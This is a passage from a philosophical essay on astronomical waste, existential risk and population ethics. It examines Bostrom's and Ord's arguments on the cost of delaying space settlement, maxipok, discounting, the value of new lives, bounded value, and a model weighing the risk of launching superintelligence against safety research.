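Newberry's overall estimate of about 10³⁰ expected lives is hard to reconcile with the table. A 1% chance of biological people settling the affectable universe would alone contribute 10⁴³ lives, so an expected total of 10³⁰ requires that chance to be less than one in 10¹⁵. Yet Newberry thinks it would be unduly sceptical to treat travel between galaxies as nearly impossible. Newberry also emphasises a more modest and defensible result, that the expected future is vast even if people never leave Earth.

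Newberry assumes that "human-life-equivalents" will remain a meaningful unit over billions of years. A reader of *How big is the cosmic endowment* objected that future minds might be immortal, copy themselves, or form swarms in which the individual isn't what matters. The number of human lives would then be a poor measure of how good the future was. Measuring in years of experience avoids the problem with immortality, but not the one with swarms.

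### The price of a second's delay

Stars are already burning their fuel, so a civilisation that starts later has less energy left to use. In 2003, Bostrom calculated the loss from delay for the Virgo Supercluster, the same region Ćirković had used under the name Local Supercluster. Bostrom assumed that it contains 10¹³ stars. He chose this region partly because the further away a place is, the more likely someone else will have settled it before we arrive.

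With 10²⁵ digital minds around each star, the supercluster could hold 10³⁸ minds at once. Setting out a century late delays arrival at every star by a century, so each century of delay loses 10³⁸ lives of 100 years. A century has about 3 × 10⁹ seconds, so the loss is roughly 3 × 10²⁸ lives a second, which Bostrom rounds up to 10²⁹. With 10¹⁰ biological people per star instead, the loss is roughly 3 × 10¹³ lives a second.

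These numbers seem to be a reason to pursue technological progress as fast as possible, because bringing settlement forward by a single second would create more lives than any ordinary charity could save. Bostrom made this argument, then explained why he drew a different conclusion.

### Why safety comes before speed

The supercluster is so large that a delay in settling it would be a huge loss, but never settling it would be a far larger one. If the stars will be useful for L years, a delay of d years loses d/L of the total, while extinction loses all of it. This ratio doesn't depend on the number of stars or the number of minds per star, so every doubtful estimate above could be wrong by many powers of ten without affecting the comparison.

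Suppose that humanity has a probability p of eventually settling the stars, and that a delay of d years would raise this by Δp. The delay breaks even when

(p + Δp) × (1 − d/L) = p, so that d = L × Δp/(p + Δp)

If success is already close to certain, the longest delay worth accepting, d, is about L × Δp, where L is how long the stars remain useful and Δp is the gain in the probability of success. If the stars remain useful for a billion years, a gain of one percentage point justifies a delay of up to ten million years. Bostrom says "over 10 million years" because galaxies last for billions of years. If the chance of success is only 50%, the same gain justifies about twice as much delay.

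Cosmic expansion gives another way to measure the yearly loss. The boundary of the affectable universe, 16.5 billion light-years away, closes in by about one light-year a year, and volume depends on the cube of the radius. The share lost each year is therefore about 3 in 16.5 billion, which Ord rounds to one part in five billion. This is roughly three galaxies a year. On his figure, the longest delays worth accepting are five times those for an L of a billion years:

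| Gain in the chance of success | Delay, if L is 1 billion years | Delay, if one part in 5 billion is lost a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 percentage point | 10 million years | 50 million years |
| 1 in a million | 1,000 years | 5,000 years |
| 1 in a billion | 1 year | 5 years |

Bostrom concludes that even the slightest effect on the chance of settlement outweighs any effect on its timing. Taken literally, this goes a little too far, since bringing settlement forward by ten years would be worth an extra risk of up to two in a billion. But nobody can estimate a policy's effect on existential risk anywhere near that precisely, and any policy that changed the date by ten years would probably change the risk by much more than that.

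For a civilisation that could convert matter efficiently into energy, unused starlight would matter little, and the main loss from starting late would come from the expansion of space. Because that loss is so small, such a civilisation could be at least as patient as Bostrom suggests.

This does not mean that humanity should wait 50 million years, because a species with a one-in-a-million chance of natural extinction each year would almost certainly be gone by then. In a single year, that risk would remove 5,000 times as much expected value as the three lost galaxies. The main drawback of waiting is therefore the danger humanity faces in the meantime, and if ending that danger required technology, a safe policy could also be a fast one. The case for patience applies to delays that reduce the total risk, including the risk during the delay.

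The same arithmetic explains why stagnation has to be permanent to count as an existential catastrophe. A dark age of 10,000 years, longer than recorded history, would reduce what humanity could eventually achieve by about two parts in a million, and one of a million years would reduce it by 0.02%. But a plateau that lasted until Earth became uninhabitable would allow only 10¹⁶ of a possible 10⁵² lives, a loss almost as large as that from extinction.

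Speed matters much more to anyone mainly concerned with people alive today, since they can benefit from technological maturity only if they live to see it. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) distinguish between Earth-originating life reaching its potential "eventually" and reaching it "soon enough" for existing people to enjoy some of the benefits.

### The maxipok rule

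Bostrom's advice to utilitarians in 2003 was to minimise existential risk. He had already proposed a similar rule of thumb, called maxipok, in *Existential Risks*, in 2002, and he restated it in 2013. The rule is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. The reasoning is clearer if expected value is written as

P(OK) × average value if OK + P(catastrophe) × average value if catastrophe

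If a catastrophe leaves almost nothing of value, the second product is negligible. If we also can't do much to change how good the OK outcomes are, the only thing left to improve is the probability of getting one.

Maxipok differs from maximin, the rule of choosing the action with the best worst case, because it takes account of how likely extinction is. Some risk of extinction will remain whatever we do. Bostrom's example is the collapse of the vacuum of space, which could begin in a distant galaxy and reach us without warning. Under maximin, we should therefore assume that we are doomed and choose whatever is best on that assumption, which Bostrom thinks would mean partying "as if there were no tomorrow".

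Bostrom also claimed that saving a billion lives would almost certainly do more good or harm through its effect on existential risk than through the lives themselves. On the Earth-only estimate, this holds if it changes the risk by more than one in ten million. With 10⁵² lives at stake, a change of one in 10⁴³ would be enough. This is of little practical help unless someone can tell whether the effect is good or bad. Saving a billion people is known to be good in itself, but it might either make civilisation more stable or speed up the invention of dangerous technology.

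Bostrom presents maxipok as an aid to setting priorities, not as an absolute principle, and accepts that there are other moral aims. As the formula shows, maxipok also depends on OK outcomes being hard to improve. Making them 10% better on average would be worth as much as raising the chance of an OK outcome from 50% to 55%. In *Better Futures*, the philosopher William MacAskill explores ways to improve the future that complement preventing near-term catastrophes.

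### When faster progress adds value

Bostrom's calculation assumes that a civilisation that starts earlier gets to enjoy the stars for longer. Whether this is so depends on what brings its history to an end. Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, sets out a way to analyse the question. He draws a curve v(t) for the value of humanity at each moment, from now until it ends at time τ. The total value of the future is the area under the curve:

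V = ∫ v(t) dt from 0 to τ = average value × duration

This works for any theory on which value is roughly a quantity that one can assign to particular times and add up. It doesn't work if what matters is the average welfare of everyone who ever lives, because that average can't be split into separate contributions from each century.

The framework shows that a future can be valuable because it is long or because each moment is very good. Ord thinks that the future could last a billion times longer than this century, and that the average century could be a billion times more valuable than this one. The two factors multiply, so the whole future might be worth a billion billion times as much as this century.

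Now suppose that every kind of progress, including moral and political progress, moves one year ahead. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), an essay published by the research organisation Forethought, Ord finds that the result depends on whether the end moves as well:

- If the end has a fixed date, such as the death of the Sun, humanity skips a year at today's level and gains one at the final level. The total changes by about v(τ) − v(0), which is a gain if the final years are better than the present.
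- If progress itself brings about the end, for example through an invention that soon destroys everyone, the end also comes a year earlier. Humanity skips a year at today's level and gets nothing in return, so the total falls by v(0).

If a civilisation lasts five centuries with values of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, its total value is 15. If it moves ahead by a century and its end date stays fixed, the values become 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, for a total of 20. If the end also comes a century earlier, the values are only 2, 3, 4 and 5, for a total of 14. Ord compares the second case to skipping an early track on an album that keeps getting better, where the listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer.

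The timing of natural catastrophes such as supervolcanic eruptions does not depend on the pace of progress. Ord thinks faster progress is more likely to bring forward nuclear war, a gradual build-up of bureaucracy and the early exhaustion of resources. Economists usually miss this problem because they model progress as continuing forever, so there is always more future to bring forward. Ord compares this to a Ponzi scheme in which each year takes its benefits from the next and the debt never comes due.

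He doesn't say which kind of ending is more likely, but the size of the gain and the loss also matters. If q is the chance that the end date is fixed, the expected change from moving ahead a year is

q × v(τ) − v(0)

In the five-century example, this is positive whenever q is above one in six. If the final year would be a billion times as valuable as the present one, q only needs to exceed one in a billion. So the possibility of a fixed end makes a uniform advance look good in expectation, unless the final years are poor or the end almost certainly moves with progress.

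Bostrom's calculation of the loss from delay is a case with a fixed end and an extremely high final value. Stars burn out whether or not anyone uses their energy, so starting a second earlier gives a civilisation one more second in which to use the entire supercluster. A civilisation that lived on stored matter would be more like Ord's second case. It could set its own pace, so starting a year later might simply mean finishing a year later, with slightly fewer galaxies.

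Both calculations leave out any change in the chance of reaching the distant future. If the stars remain useful for five billion years, a burst of progress that moved everything ahead by a year would add about one part in five billion to the total. An increase in existential risk of more than one in five billion would outweigh that gain. Ord considers whether progress might instead make humanity safer by protecting it from natural disasters. He doubts that this could settle the question, because the natural extinction risk is small and progress seems to be adding greater dangers.

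A better aim may be to advance some kinds of progress relative to others, which Ord calls differential progress. For instance, better institutions could arrive before more destructive weapons. But if advancing everything would be harmful and advancing only the safer parts would help, then advancing only the rest would be even worse than advancing everything. The case for differential progress may therefore also support delaying some science and technology. Ord's argument is about when progress happens and does not directly challenge the view that progress is better than stasis, so a society could slow down a dangerous technology and still aim for technological maturity.

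## Must new lives and distant times count fully?

By Bostrom's estimate for biological people, humanity could miss out on 10³⁴ years of good human life if it never reaches technological maturity. Whether this is a loss depends largely on whether creating happy people is good, and philosophers disagree about that. If it isn't good, the loss is limited to the harm to people alive today and to the projects they care about. If later years count for less, the loss is still enormous, but reaching maturity safely no longer has clear priority over reaching it quickly.

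### The total view

On the total view, an outcome is better the more wellbeing it contains, including the wellbeing of people who would not otherwise exist. The 10³⁴ years amount to 10³² lives of a century each, and on this view every one counts in full. The main support for the view is impartiality. If a life is good for the person who lives it, it seems arbitrary to ignore that good because the person doesn't exist yet.

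The best-known difficulty for the total view is the repugnant conclusion, which Parfit described in 1984. Suppose ten billion people have wonderful lives worth 100 each, on a scale where a life worth 0 is neither good nor bad for the person living it. Two trillion people with lives worth only 1 each would have twice the total, so the total view ranks that outcome higher.

This conclusion is harder to avoid than it looks. Suppose ten billion people have lives worth 100, and another ten billion with lives worth 10 are added without affecting anyone already there. The result seems no worse. Bringing all twenty billion to 60 then seems better, since it raises the total and makes everyone equal. Repeating the two steps leads to a vast population with lives barely worth living. In 2021, more than two dozen philosophers and economists argued in the journal *Utilitas* that an adequate theory need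 not avoid the repugnant conclusion.

The objection weakens the total view more than it weakens the case for maturity, because someone can deny that trillions of barely good lives are better than ten billion wonderful ones and still think that 10³² wonderful lives are better than ten billion.

### Critical levels, averages and limits

A critical-level view counts a new life as an improvement only if its welfare is above some level c:

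value = sum of (welfare − c) over everyone who ever lives

This blocks the repugnant conclusion, because if c is 20, adding lives worth 1 lowers the value. But adding 100 people at 10 then changes the value by −1,000, while adding one person at −900 changes it by −920, so creating one person in torment counts as better than creating 100 who are mildly happy. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius called this the sadistic conclusion.

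If future lives are worth 100 each, a critical level of 20 reduces the value of the 10³⁴ years by only a fifth. If they are worth 15 each, the same critical level makes the mature future astronomically bad. A critical level therefore matters mostly for whether the future's value is positive or negative, and anyone who accepts one needs to know how good future lives would be.

The average view ranks outcomes by the average welfare of everyone who ever lives. It fits the way we compare living standards between countries, and it avoids the repugnant conclusion. But on this view, whether to have a child depends on how happy the ancient Egyptians were, which Parfit thought absurd. The view also implies that adding people in torment can be an improvement if everyone else is in even worse torment.

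Variable-value views, which the philosopher Thomas Hurka and the economist Yew-Kwang Ng developed in the 1980s, are a compromise. Extra lives add a lot when few people have lived and almost nothing when very many have. One simple version, for n people in all, is

value = average welfare × K × n/(n + K)

This is close to the total when n is far below K, and close to K times the average when n is far above K. The view is appealing because losing the last thousand people seems worse than losing a thousand out of a trillion. Its main difficulty is that it makes the value of a new life depend on how many unrelated people exist elsewhere. If n includes aliens and there are many of them, human extinction might hardly matter on this view.

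An invented example shows how much the choice of theory affects the loss. About 120 billion people have lived so far. Suppose their lives were worth 10 on average. A plateau on Earth would add 10¹⁶ lives worth 50 each, while maturity would add 10³² lives worth 100 each. K is 10¹² and the critical level is 20.

| View | Share of the mature outcome's value lost through extinction now | Share lost through a plateau |
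| --- | --- | --- |
| Total | almost all | almost all |
| Critical level | slightly more than all | almost all |
| Average | 90% | 50% |
| Variable value | 99% | 50% |
| Person-affecting | only what living people lose | only what living people lose |

On the average and variable-value views, a plateau loses half the value because lives there are half as good as lives at maturity. If they were equally good, the plateau would lose almost nothing, however many galaxies stayed empty. These views support reaching maturity only to the extent that it makes lives better. They also give little reason to prefer 10³² excellent lives to 10¹⁶.

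### Making people happy or making happy people

The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote in 1973, "We are in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." On such a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist anyway. People who never exist lose nothing, so on this view the 10³⁴ years add nothing to the loss, except any part that people now living would have enjoyed.

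This fits common judgements about having children. Few people think a couple wrongs anyone by not having a child who would have been happy. But most think it would be wrong to conceive a child who would live in constant pain. This asymmetry is hard to explain. If never existing can't be worse for the happy child, it is unclear how it could be better for the miserable one.

The philosopher Johann Frick has compared creating people to making promises. We have reason to keep any promise we make, but no reason to make promises just so that we can keep them. In the same way, we may have reason to ensure that anyone who exists has a good life, but creating nobody would satisfy that reason equally well.

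On a cosmic scale, the asymmetry implies that reaching maturity would be a catastrophe even if nearly everyone were happy. If one in a million of the 10³⁴ years of life were miserable, there would be 10²⁸ years of misery, and nothing would offset it if new happiness counts for nothing. Defenders can avoid this by letting the happiness of some new people compensate for the misery of others, but then new happiness does count for something.

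Another difficulty is the non-identity problem. A policy of using up natural resources affects when people meet and have children. After a few generations, nobody alive would have existed under a different policy. If their lives are worth living, the policy was not worse for any of them, yet it still seems wrong. Bostrom argued in a 2003 note that any action that matters much for the future will lead to different sperm fertilising different eggs, so it typically won't change the welfare of any future people except those already conceived.

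A strict person-affecting view therefore leaves out the quality of the distant future as well as its size. If two mature futures would contain different people, with wonderful lives in one and barely good lives in the other, the view gives no reason to prefer either. This seems unacceptable. Wider versions compare how well off people are in each outcome, whoever they are, so they give a reason to improve the quality of future lives but not to increase their number.

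### Living people might still have a stake

Bostrom argued that even a person-affecting utilitarian could have an enormous stake in settling space. He first assumed that nobody now alive would survive to benefit. Extinction would then deprive each living person of about 40 years of life on average, a disaster on the same broad scale as poverty, hunger and disease. Reducing existential risk would be very important but would have to compete with other causes.

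Small risks can matter a great deal even on this narrower count. *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026) describes a dispute about whether particle collider experiments could destroy Earth. An upper bound of 2 × 10⁻⁵ on the probability still allows for about 100,000 expected deaths among people already alive.

The stakes change if some people alive today might live long enough to share in the results, perhaps because medicine halts ageing. Given how often technological forecasts fail, Bostrom thought it overconfident to put the chance of this below 1%. He suggested that the survivors might have billions of years of subjective life. A 1% chance of one billion years is ten million expected years, or 250,000 times the 40 years each person would otherwise lose. This comparison assumes that a person's billionth year is worth about as much as the fortieth, which Bostrom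 regarded as an open question.

A person-affecting utilitarian must therefore weigh speed against safety. About 170,000 people die every day, so with each year of delay, about 0.75% of the people who could have benefited die first. That is as bad as a 0.75% relative fall in the chance of success. On the total view, a year's delay loses about one part in five billion of the potential value, because galaxies move out of reach. The proportional loss from delay is nearly 40 million times larger for someone who counts only people now alive.

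### A model of the gamble

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, turned this trade-off into a model. Superintelligence is the technology that would end ageing in the model, but launching it might kill everyone. Without it, people have 40 years left on average. With it, their yearly risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old today, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only options are to launch now or never, launching raises life expectancy when the risk x satisfies

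(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so that x < 97%

The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If a successful launch added only 20 years, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

Waiting becomes worthwhile if safety research can reduce the risk. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), m₁ the rate afterwards (1/1,400), P the current risk of catastrophe and λ the rate at which research reduces it. Waiting stops paying when

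m₀(1 − P) = λP + m₁

The left side is the cost of people dying before they can benefit. The right side is the gain in safety plus a small allowance for the time they live in the meantime. Solving for P gives the risk at which to launch:

P = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + λ)

| Yearly fall in risk | Risk at which to launch | Wait if the risk starts at 50% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 97% | none |
| 1% | 69% | none |
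| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.7 years |

The longest delays come when the risk starts very high and progress in reducing it is moderately fast. Slower progress gives people little reason to wait, while faster progress soon lowers the risk enough that they no longer need to.

Bostrom then calculates that, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, discounting future years at 3% lengthens the wait from 9.4 to 11.3 years. If life after launch is also twice as good, the wait falls to 6.7 years. If people also value each additional year less than the one before, it rises to 8.4. Old, sick and poor people should generally want an earlier launch than young and comfortable ones, so giving priority to the worst off shortens the wait.

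Safety research may also go fastest once there is a finished system to study. Bostrom therefore favours moving quickly until such a system exists and then pausing for months or a few years before using it widely. The length of the pause depends on how fast safety research progresses, which nobody has measured. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, treats the productivity of safety research as the central unknown.

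The same method gives a very different answer on the total view. Deaths before launch no longer reduce the value of success much, because other people can enjoy it. If the expansion of the universe were the only source of loss from delay, the acceptable risk in the 10% row would be about two in a billion, and reducing the risk from 50% to that level would take 184 years. If humanity also runs a 1-in-1,000 risk of some other existential catastrophe each year while it waits, the acceptable risk rises to about 0.9% and the wait falls to 38 years. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, had already found that risks of a few per cent could be rational for humanity to accept, and that selfish actors should accept more.

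### Objections to the model

The mathematician Olle Häggström objects to counting only people alive today, and argues in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom also leaves out much of what those people want. Bostrom does consider people's concern for their relatives, and thinks wanting more time for one's grandchildren roughly cancels out wanting to save one's parents. But this covers only relatives who already exist. Häggström cares about future generations too, and thinks most people would find it absurd to accept a large risk of extinction for the chance to live to 1,000. He would want the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone took such a risk.

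Critics made related points on the forum LessWrong. Jan Kulveit noted that people want the world to continue and to live in one they understand. Oliver Habryka argued that by the same reasoning, past generations should have staked everything on slim chances of immortality. On the model's numbers, any generation with more than about a 3% chance of living 1,400 years would have done better to take the bet, even if failure meant extinction. Bostrom replied in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he regards the person-affecting view as one possible voice in a "moral parliament", in which several theories share influence, and doesn't consider it correct on its own.

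People's preferences seem to lie between the two sides. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, put a version of Parfit's comparison to members of the public. Less than a quarter of the American participants judged the step from near-extinction to extinction to be worse than the step from no catastrophe to near-extinction. The share rose to more than three quarters when participants were told to imagine that humanity, if it survived, would have a future much better than the present. Many people evidently care about what extinction would prevent, at least once they think about it.

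Another problem doesn't depend on surveys. Bostrom's notes to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* allow the risk to stand for the expected share of people who die, so the model treats a 19% chance that everyone dies exactly like the certain death of 19% of people chosen at random. Anyone who cares even slightly about later generations should think the first is worse, because it might leave no survivors. Yet most people would reject even the second, although the rest would live longer. They may do so partly because they see killing people as different from allowing a risky technology to go ahead, but their refusal suggests that life expectancy alone is a poor guide to what is acceptable.

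### Discounting the future

Bostrom's 2003 argument assumed that a good thing counts the same whenever it happens. He added that "some degree" of time-discounting would not change the conclusion. That is true of his claim that the loss is huge, but not of his claim that safety should come before speed.

The discounting at issue is pure time preference, which gives later goods less weight even if they are certain to happen. People have other reasons to be wary of distant benefits. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* argues that people reject plans whose benefits would arrive over a billion years mainly because nobody can predict that far ahead. That uncertainty should be reflected in the probabilities, and adding a discount rate for it would count it twice.

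At a discount rate of 1% a year, goods a century away keep about 37% of their weight. If the Sun powered 10²⁵ digital minds a century from now, they would still count for about 450 trillion times as much as today's population. They would count for less than today's population only if they began more than about 3,500 years from now. So the loss from one star alone would be enormous even at a discount rate that sounds substantial.

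The Andromeda galaxy is 2.5 million light-years away, so even at nearly the speed of light, settlers would take at least 2.5 million years to reach it. At a discount rate of 1% a year, a life there would count for about 10⁻¹⁰⁹⁰⁰ as much as a life today, and no achievable number of minds could make up for that. Nearby stars would still add some value. If settlers travelled at half the speed of light and stars were everywhere as common as they are near the Sun, all the stars they ever reached would be worth as much as about 12,000 stars reached today. About 99% of that value would lie within 420 light-years of Earth.

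Delay also becomes far more expensive. At 1% a year, putting everything off by a year costs as much as a 1% relative fall in the chance of success. Lower rates allow more patience:

| Yearly discount rate | Weight of a life in Andromeda | Longest delay worth a 1-point gain in a near-certain success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 10⁻¹⁰⁹⁰⁰ | 1 year |
| 0.1% | 10⁻¹⁰⁸⁶ | 10 years |
| 0.01% | 10⁻¹⁰⁹ | 100 years |
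| 0.0001% | 8% | 10,000 years |

Without discounting, the same gain justified a delay of at least ten million years. At a discount rate of 1% a year, bringing settlement forward by ten years would be worth doing even if it reduced the chance of success by almost 10% in relative terms. Galaxies that take ten billion years to reach keep more than a third of their weight only if the rate is no higher than one part in ten billion a year. Bostrom's full estimates can hold at a rate that low, but not at the rates economists typically use.

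The case against any pure time preference is strong. At a rate of 1% a year, one death today counts as much as about 22,000 deaths in a thousand years, although each later victim would suffer just as much. The Cambridge philosopher and economist Frank Ramsey called such discounting "ethically indefensible" in 1928. Bostrom, however, mentions that utilitarians might have to compromise if our actions could affect infinitely many people. The totals may then be infinite whatever we do, and discounting is one way to keep them finite.

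A discount rate that declines over time would let distant galaxies count again, but it can make people's plans inconsistent. Someone might prefer to wait an extra year for a larger benefit when both dates are a century away, then change their mind as the dates approach, despite learning nothing new.

### Humanity as a shared project

Some reasons to care about the future don't involve adding up lives. The philosopher Robert Adams, whom Bostrom quotes in his 2013 paper, described the future of humanity as a vast project that people share across generations. It includes the search for knowledge, artistic traditions, the hope for a more just society, and the wish that our grandchildren will have grandchildren. Adams thought we owe "some loyalty to this project of the human future", and that even visitors from another planet would owe it respect.

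Bostrom adds that we may have duties to the past. Earlier generations built up an inheritance and passed it on to us, so we may be obliged to look after it and hand it on. These reasons avoid the non-identity problem because the identities of the dead and the living are already fixed. They also give us a reason to prefer our own descendants to unrelated aliens who would use the same galaxies equally well, because the aliens would not continue the same project.

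But they support survival much more clearly than maturity. A prosperous plateau could keep traditions and families going for a billion years. It would frustrate the search for knowledge if the technology needed for further discoveries never arrived, and it might frustrate some hopes of exploring space. That would be a serious loss, but nothing in Adams's view implies that it becomes 10¹⁶ times as bad when 10¹⁶ times as many lives go unlived.

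Samuel Scheffler, in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), argued that the value we find in our own lives depends on people living after us. He imagined a person who knows that they will live to a normal age but that Earth will be destroyed 30 days after their death, and a world in which nobody dies early but no more children are born. He expected many activities to seem pointless in either case. There would be little reason to start a long search for a cancer cure, and even art and scholarship might lose much of their appeal. Extinction soon after our deaths would therefore harm us now, if we knew it was coming.

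This gives even a person-affecting view a reason to care about later generations, but that reason is much weaker for the distant future. Few people lose interest in their work because the Sun will one day make Earth uninhabitable, so their sense of purpose seems to depend on a long future but not an astronomically long one.

### Does the date of extinction matter?

James Lenman's *On Becoming Extinct* (2002) challenged the assumption that a longer future is better. Humanity will die out eventually, because physics allows nothing to live forever. Lenman asked why, from an impersonal standpoint, it should matter whether that happens sooner or later. We don't usually think the universe is worse because humans occupy only one planet, so he doubted that it is worse if they occupy only a short stretch of time. He accepted that people alive now have their own reasons to avoid extinction, since it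 would cut their lives short and wreck their projects. But any generation would have such reasons, so they don't show that it is better for the last generation to come later.

Someone who holds the total view can agree that the date itself is unimportant. If a fixed number of equally good lives took place a million years later, nothing would be better or worse. On this view, a later extinction is normally better because more good lives fit in before it. Lenman's comparison with space can support either side, since anyone who thinks that more good lives are better will also regard the emptiness of other planets as a loss, which was Bostrom's starting point. The disagreement is therefore about whether adding happy people improves the world, which is the question Narveson raised.

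Nobody has settled that disagreement, but Bostrom gives a reason for seeking maturity despite the uncertainty. If we don't yet know what is valuable, it makes sense to preserve and improve our ability to find out and to act on the answer. Extinction would end the inquiry, while a plateau would leave people free to continue it for a billion years but unable to fill the galaxies with life if they concluded that doing so would be good.

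## Does value keep rising with resources?

Although more money does little for a billionaire, a second planet of happy people may be worth as much as the first. The case for technological maturity depends on such gains continuing across billions of galaxies. If value has an upper limit instead, reaching maturity may still matter a great deal while settling distant galaxies hardly matters. The largest estimates also assume that minds running on computers would have experiences, and nobody knows whether they would.

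### More wealth or more lives

Once someone's basic needs are met, extra wealth adds less and less to their wellbeing. Bostrom made this point in 2003, when he wrote that Bill Gates does not seem dramatically better off than many people of modest means. In surveys, each doubling of income adds roughly the same amount to life satisfaction. The Sun gives out about twenty trillion times the energy humanity now uses, so sharing its output among people now alive would double the energy available to each of them about 44 times. That might be a large improvement, but it would not make anyone's life trillions of times better.

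The same energy could instead support twenty trillion times as many people at today's rate of consumption. If the worth of a life doesn't depend on how many other lives there are, total value rises in proportion to resources, because a civilisation can repeat around a second star whatever it did around the first.

Bostrom also thought that people already alive might keep benefiting from more resources if they used them to live longer or expand their mental powers. He saw no clear reason why those benefits must fall off sharply. This matters most on a person-affecting view. There is little evidence either way, since nobody has lived far beyond a normal human lifespan. A mind with a fixed memory would eventually have to forget its past to store new memories, so very long lives may keep adding value only if the mind grows too.

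### If value has a limit

A simple formula for value with an upper limit is

value = R/(R + K)

where R is the resources a civilisation uses and K is the amount that secures half of all possible value. Suppose K is the output of one star and there are 10²² stars within reach, the middle of Ord's range. The table compares this with a linear view:

| Resources used | Share of possible value, linear | Share of possible value, bounded |
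| --- | --- | --- |
| Sunlight that reaches Earth | 5 × 10⁻³² | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| The Sun's whole output | 10⁻²² | 50% |
| 100 stars | 10⁻²⁰ | 99% |
| The Milky Way | 2.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | all but 4 parts in a trillion |
| Every reachable star | 100% | all but 1 part in 10²² |

On the bounded view, a civilisation that used the Sun fully would secure half of all possible value. Permanent stagnation on Earth would still lose nearly all the value possible. But slow spacecraft, rival civilisations and the accelerating expansion of space would hardly matter, because a hundred stars would be enough to secure almost all of it.

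Physics doesn't determine K. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, describe a "common-sense utopia" in which 100 billion wonderfully happy people live in freedom and peace on an Earth with its natural environment restored. Many people's first reaction is that this would be at least half as good as any possible future. At today's consumption per person, 100 billion people would use less than a trillionth of the Sun's output. If K, the resource level at which value reaches half its maximum, is that low, a civilisation that used all the sunlight reaching Earth would secure about 99.9% of possible value. Stagnation at a sufficiently high level of resources would then lose almost nothing, so whether stagnation is a catastrophe depends on the level at which growth stops.

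It also matters whether the limit applies to the whole universe or only to what humanity adds. Suppose other civilisations already use B units of resources as well as we would. Humanity's contribution is then

(B + R)/(B + R + K) − B/(B + K) = KR/[(B + K)(B + R + K)]

If B is much larger than R, the denominator hardly changes as R grows, so the contribution is almost proportional to R. Humanity's thousandth galaxy then adds about as much value as its first. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the universe is probably so large and so full of other civilisations that a limit on its total value would make no practical difference to us.

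Applying the limit only to humanity's contribution avoids this, but then a galaxy of happy people would add almost nothing if humanity had already settled many others, and a great deal if aliens had settled them instead. It is hard to see why the good those people enjoy should depend on who settled the other galaxies.

### Variety, achievement and knowledge

The value of some goods does seem to level off as resources grow. A civilisation needs to discover the laws of physics only once, and rediscovering them in another galaxy adds little. Great achievements may matter partly because they are rare. If variety matters, the billionth similar society adds less value than the second.

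Value could also rise forever but very slowly. Suppose it grows with the logarithm of the number of lives, so that multiplying the number of lives by ten always adds one unit. A plateau on Earth with 10¹⁶ lives would score 16, and a mature future with 10⁵² lives would score 52. The plateau would lose almost all of the lives but only about 69% of the value, which is still a serious loss.

Variety may be harder to exhaust than it seems. If a brain's connections take 100 terabytes to describe, as Armstrong and Sandberg estimated, there are about 10 to the power of 240 trillion possible patterns. Almost none of them would work as minds, but the number that would could still vastly exceed 10⁵². The variety that anyone cares about might run out sooner, since a difference of one memory between two minds is hardly interesting.

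Bostrom replied to such worries that the conclusion holds as long as some significant component of the good is additive. Suppose 99.9% of a plateau's value came from variety and knowledge that could grow no further, and 0.1% from the sum of its happy lives. Maturity would multiply that sum by 10³⁶, so total value would rise about 10³³-fold.

The reply depends on setting the weights at the scale of the plateau. If the number of happy lives instead accounts for 0.1% of the value of the best possible future, a small civilisation with all the variety and knowledge anyone could want would lose at most 0.1% of that value.

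Moorhouse and MacAskill discuss the same problem for someone who is unsure whether value is bounded, and give a good reason not to set the scale at the best possible future. Around the 1920s, cosmologists began to realise that the universe humanity could affect was more than a billion times larger than anyone had thought. If the value of filling it stayed the same, each happy life would have counted for less than a billionth as much as before. Setting the scale at familiar outcomes avoids that, but it lets a theory that assigns enormous values dominate even if we think it is unlikely to be true. They don't claim to have settled how to compare the theories.

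### Is our universe too small to care about?

The computer engineer Wei Dai pointed out in a 2014 LessWrong post that even the roughly 10¹²⁰ operations that could be performed in our universe are few compared with the unlimited computation people once thought possible.

Dai imagined two people, Tom and Eve, who don't yet know how many operations the universe allows. They think it is equally likely to allow 10¹²⁰ or vastly more. Tom wants as much total wellbeing as possible, while Eve cares mainly about herself. They agree that if the universe is small, Tom will give Eve all he owns, $1 million, and if it is vast, Eve will give Tom $100,000. Tom is happy with these terms because a little more influence over a vast universe is worth far more to him than a lot of influence over a small one.

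The same bargain could take place within one person who is unsure which moral theory is right. In a moral parliament, delegates for the theory that values every extra galaxy would give up votes in small universes to gain votes in vast ones. We seem to live in a small universe, so those delegates would now have little influence, and the person should stop caring much about unused galaxies.

Dai didn't endorse this conclusion and admitted to still caring about the waste. The later post *Beyond Astronomical Waste* accepts that a total utilitarian may reject the argument, and considers possible sources of value larger than anything in our universe. The argument's main weakness is that nobody made the deal. Some decision theories may justify honouring an agreement that would have been attractive beforehand, but on ordinary reasoning someone who already knows the outcome has no reason to honour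 it.

### Minds that benefit more from resources

A mature civilisation could also change how much wellbeing each unit of resources produces. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into wellbeing. The idea comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's "utility monster", which gains so much from everyone else's sacrifices that utilitarianism seems to require us to give it everything. Nozick meant this as an objection to utilitarianism, but Shulman and Bostrom argue that such beings could exist and list nine ways to create them.

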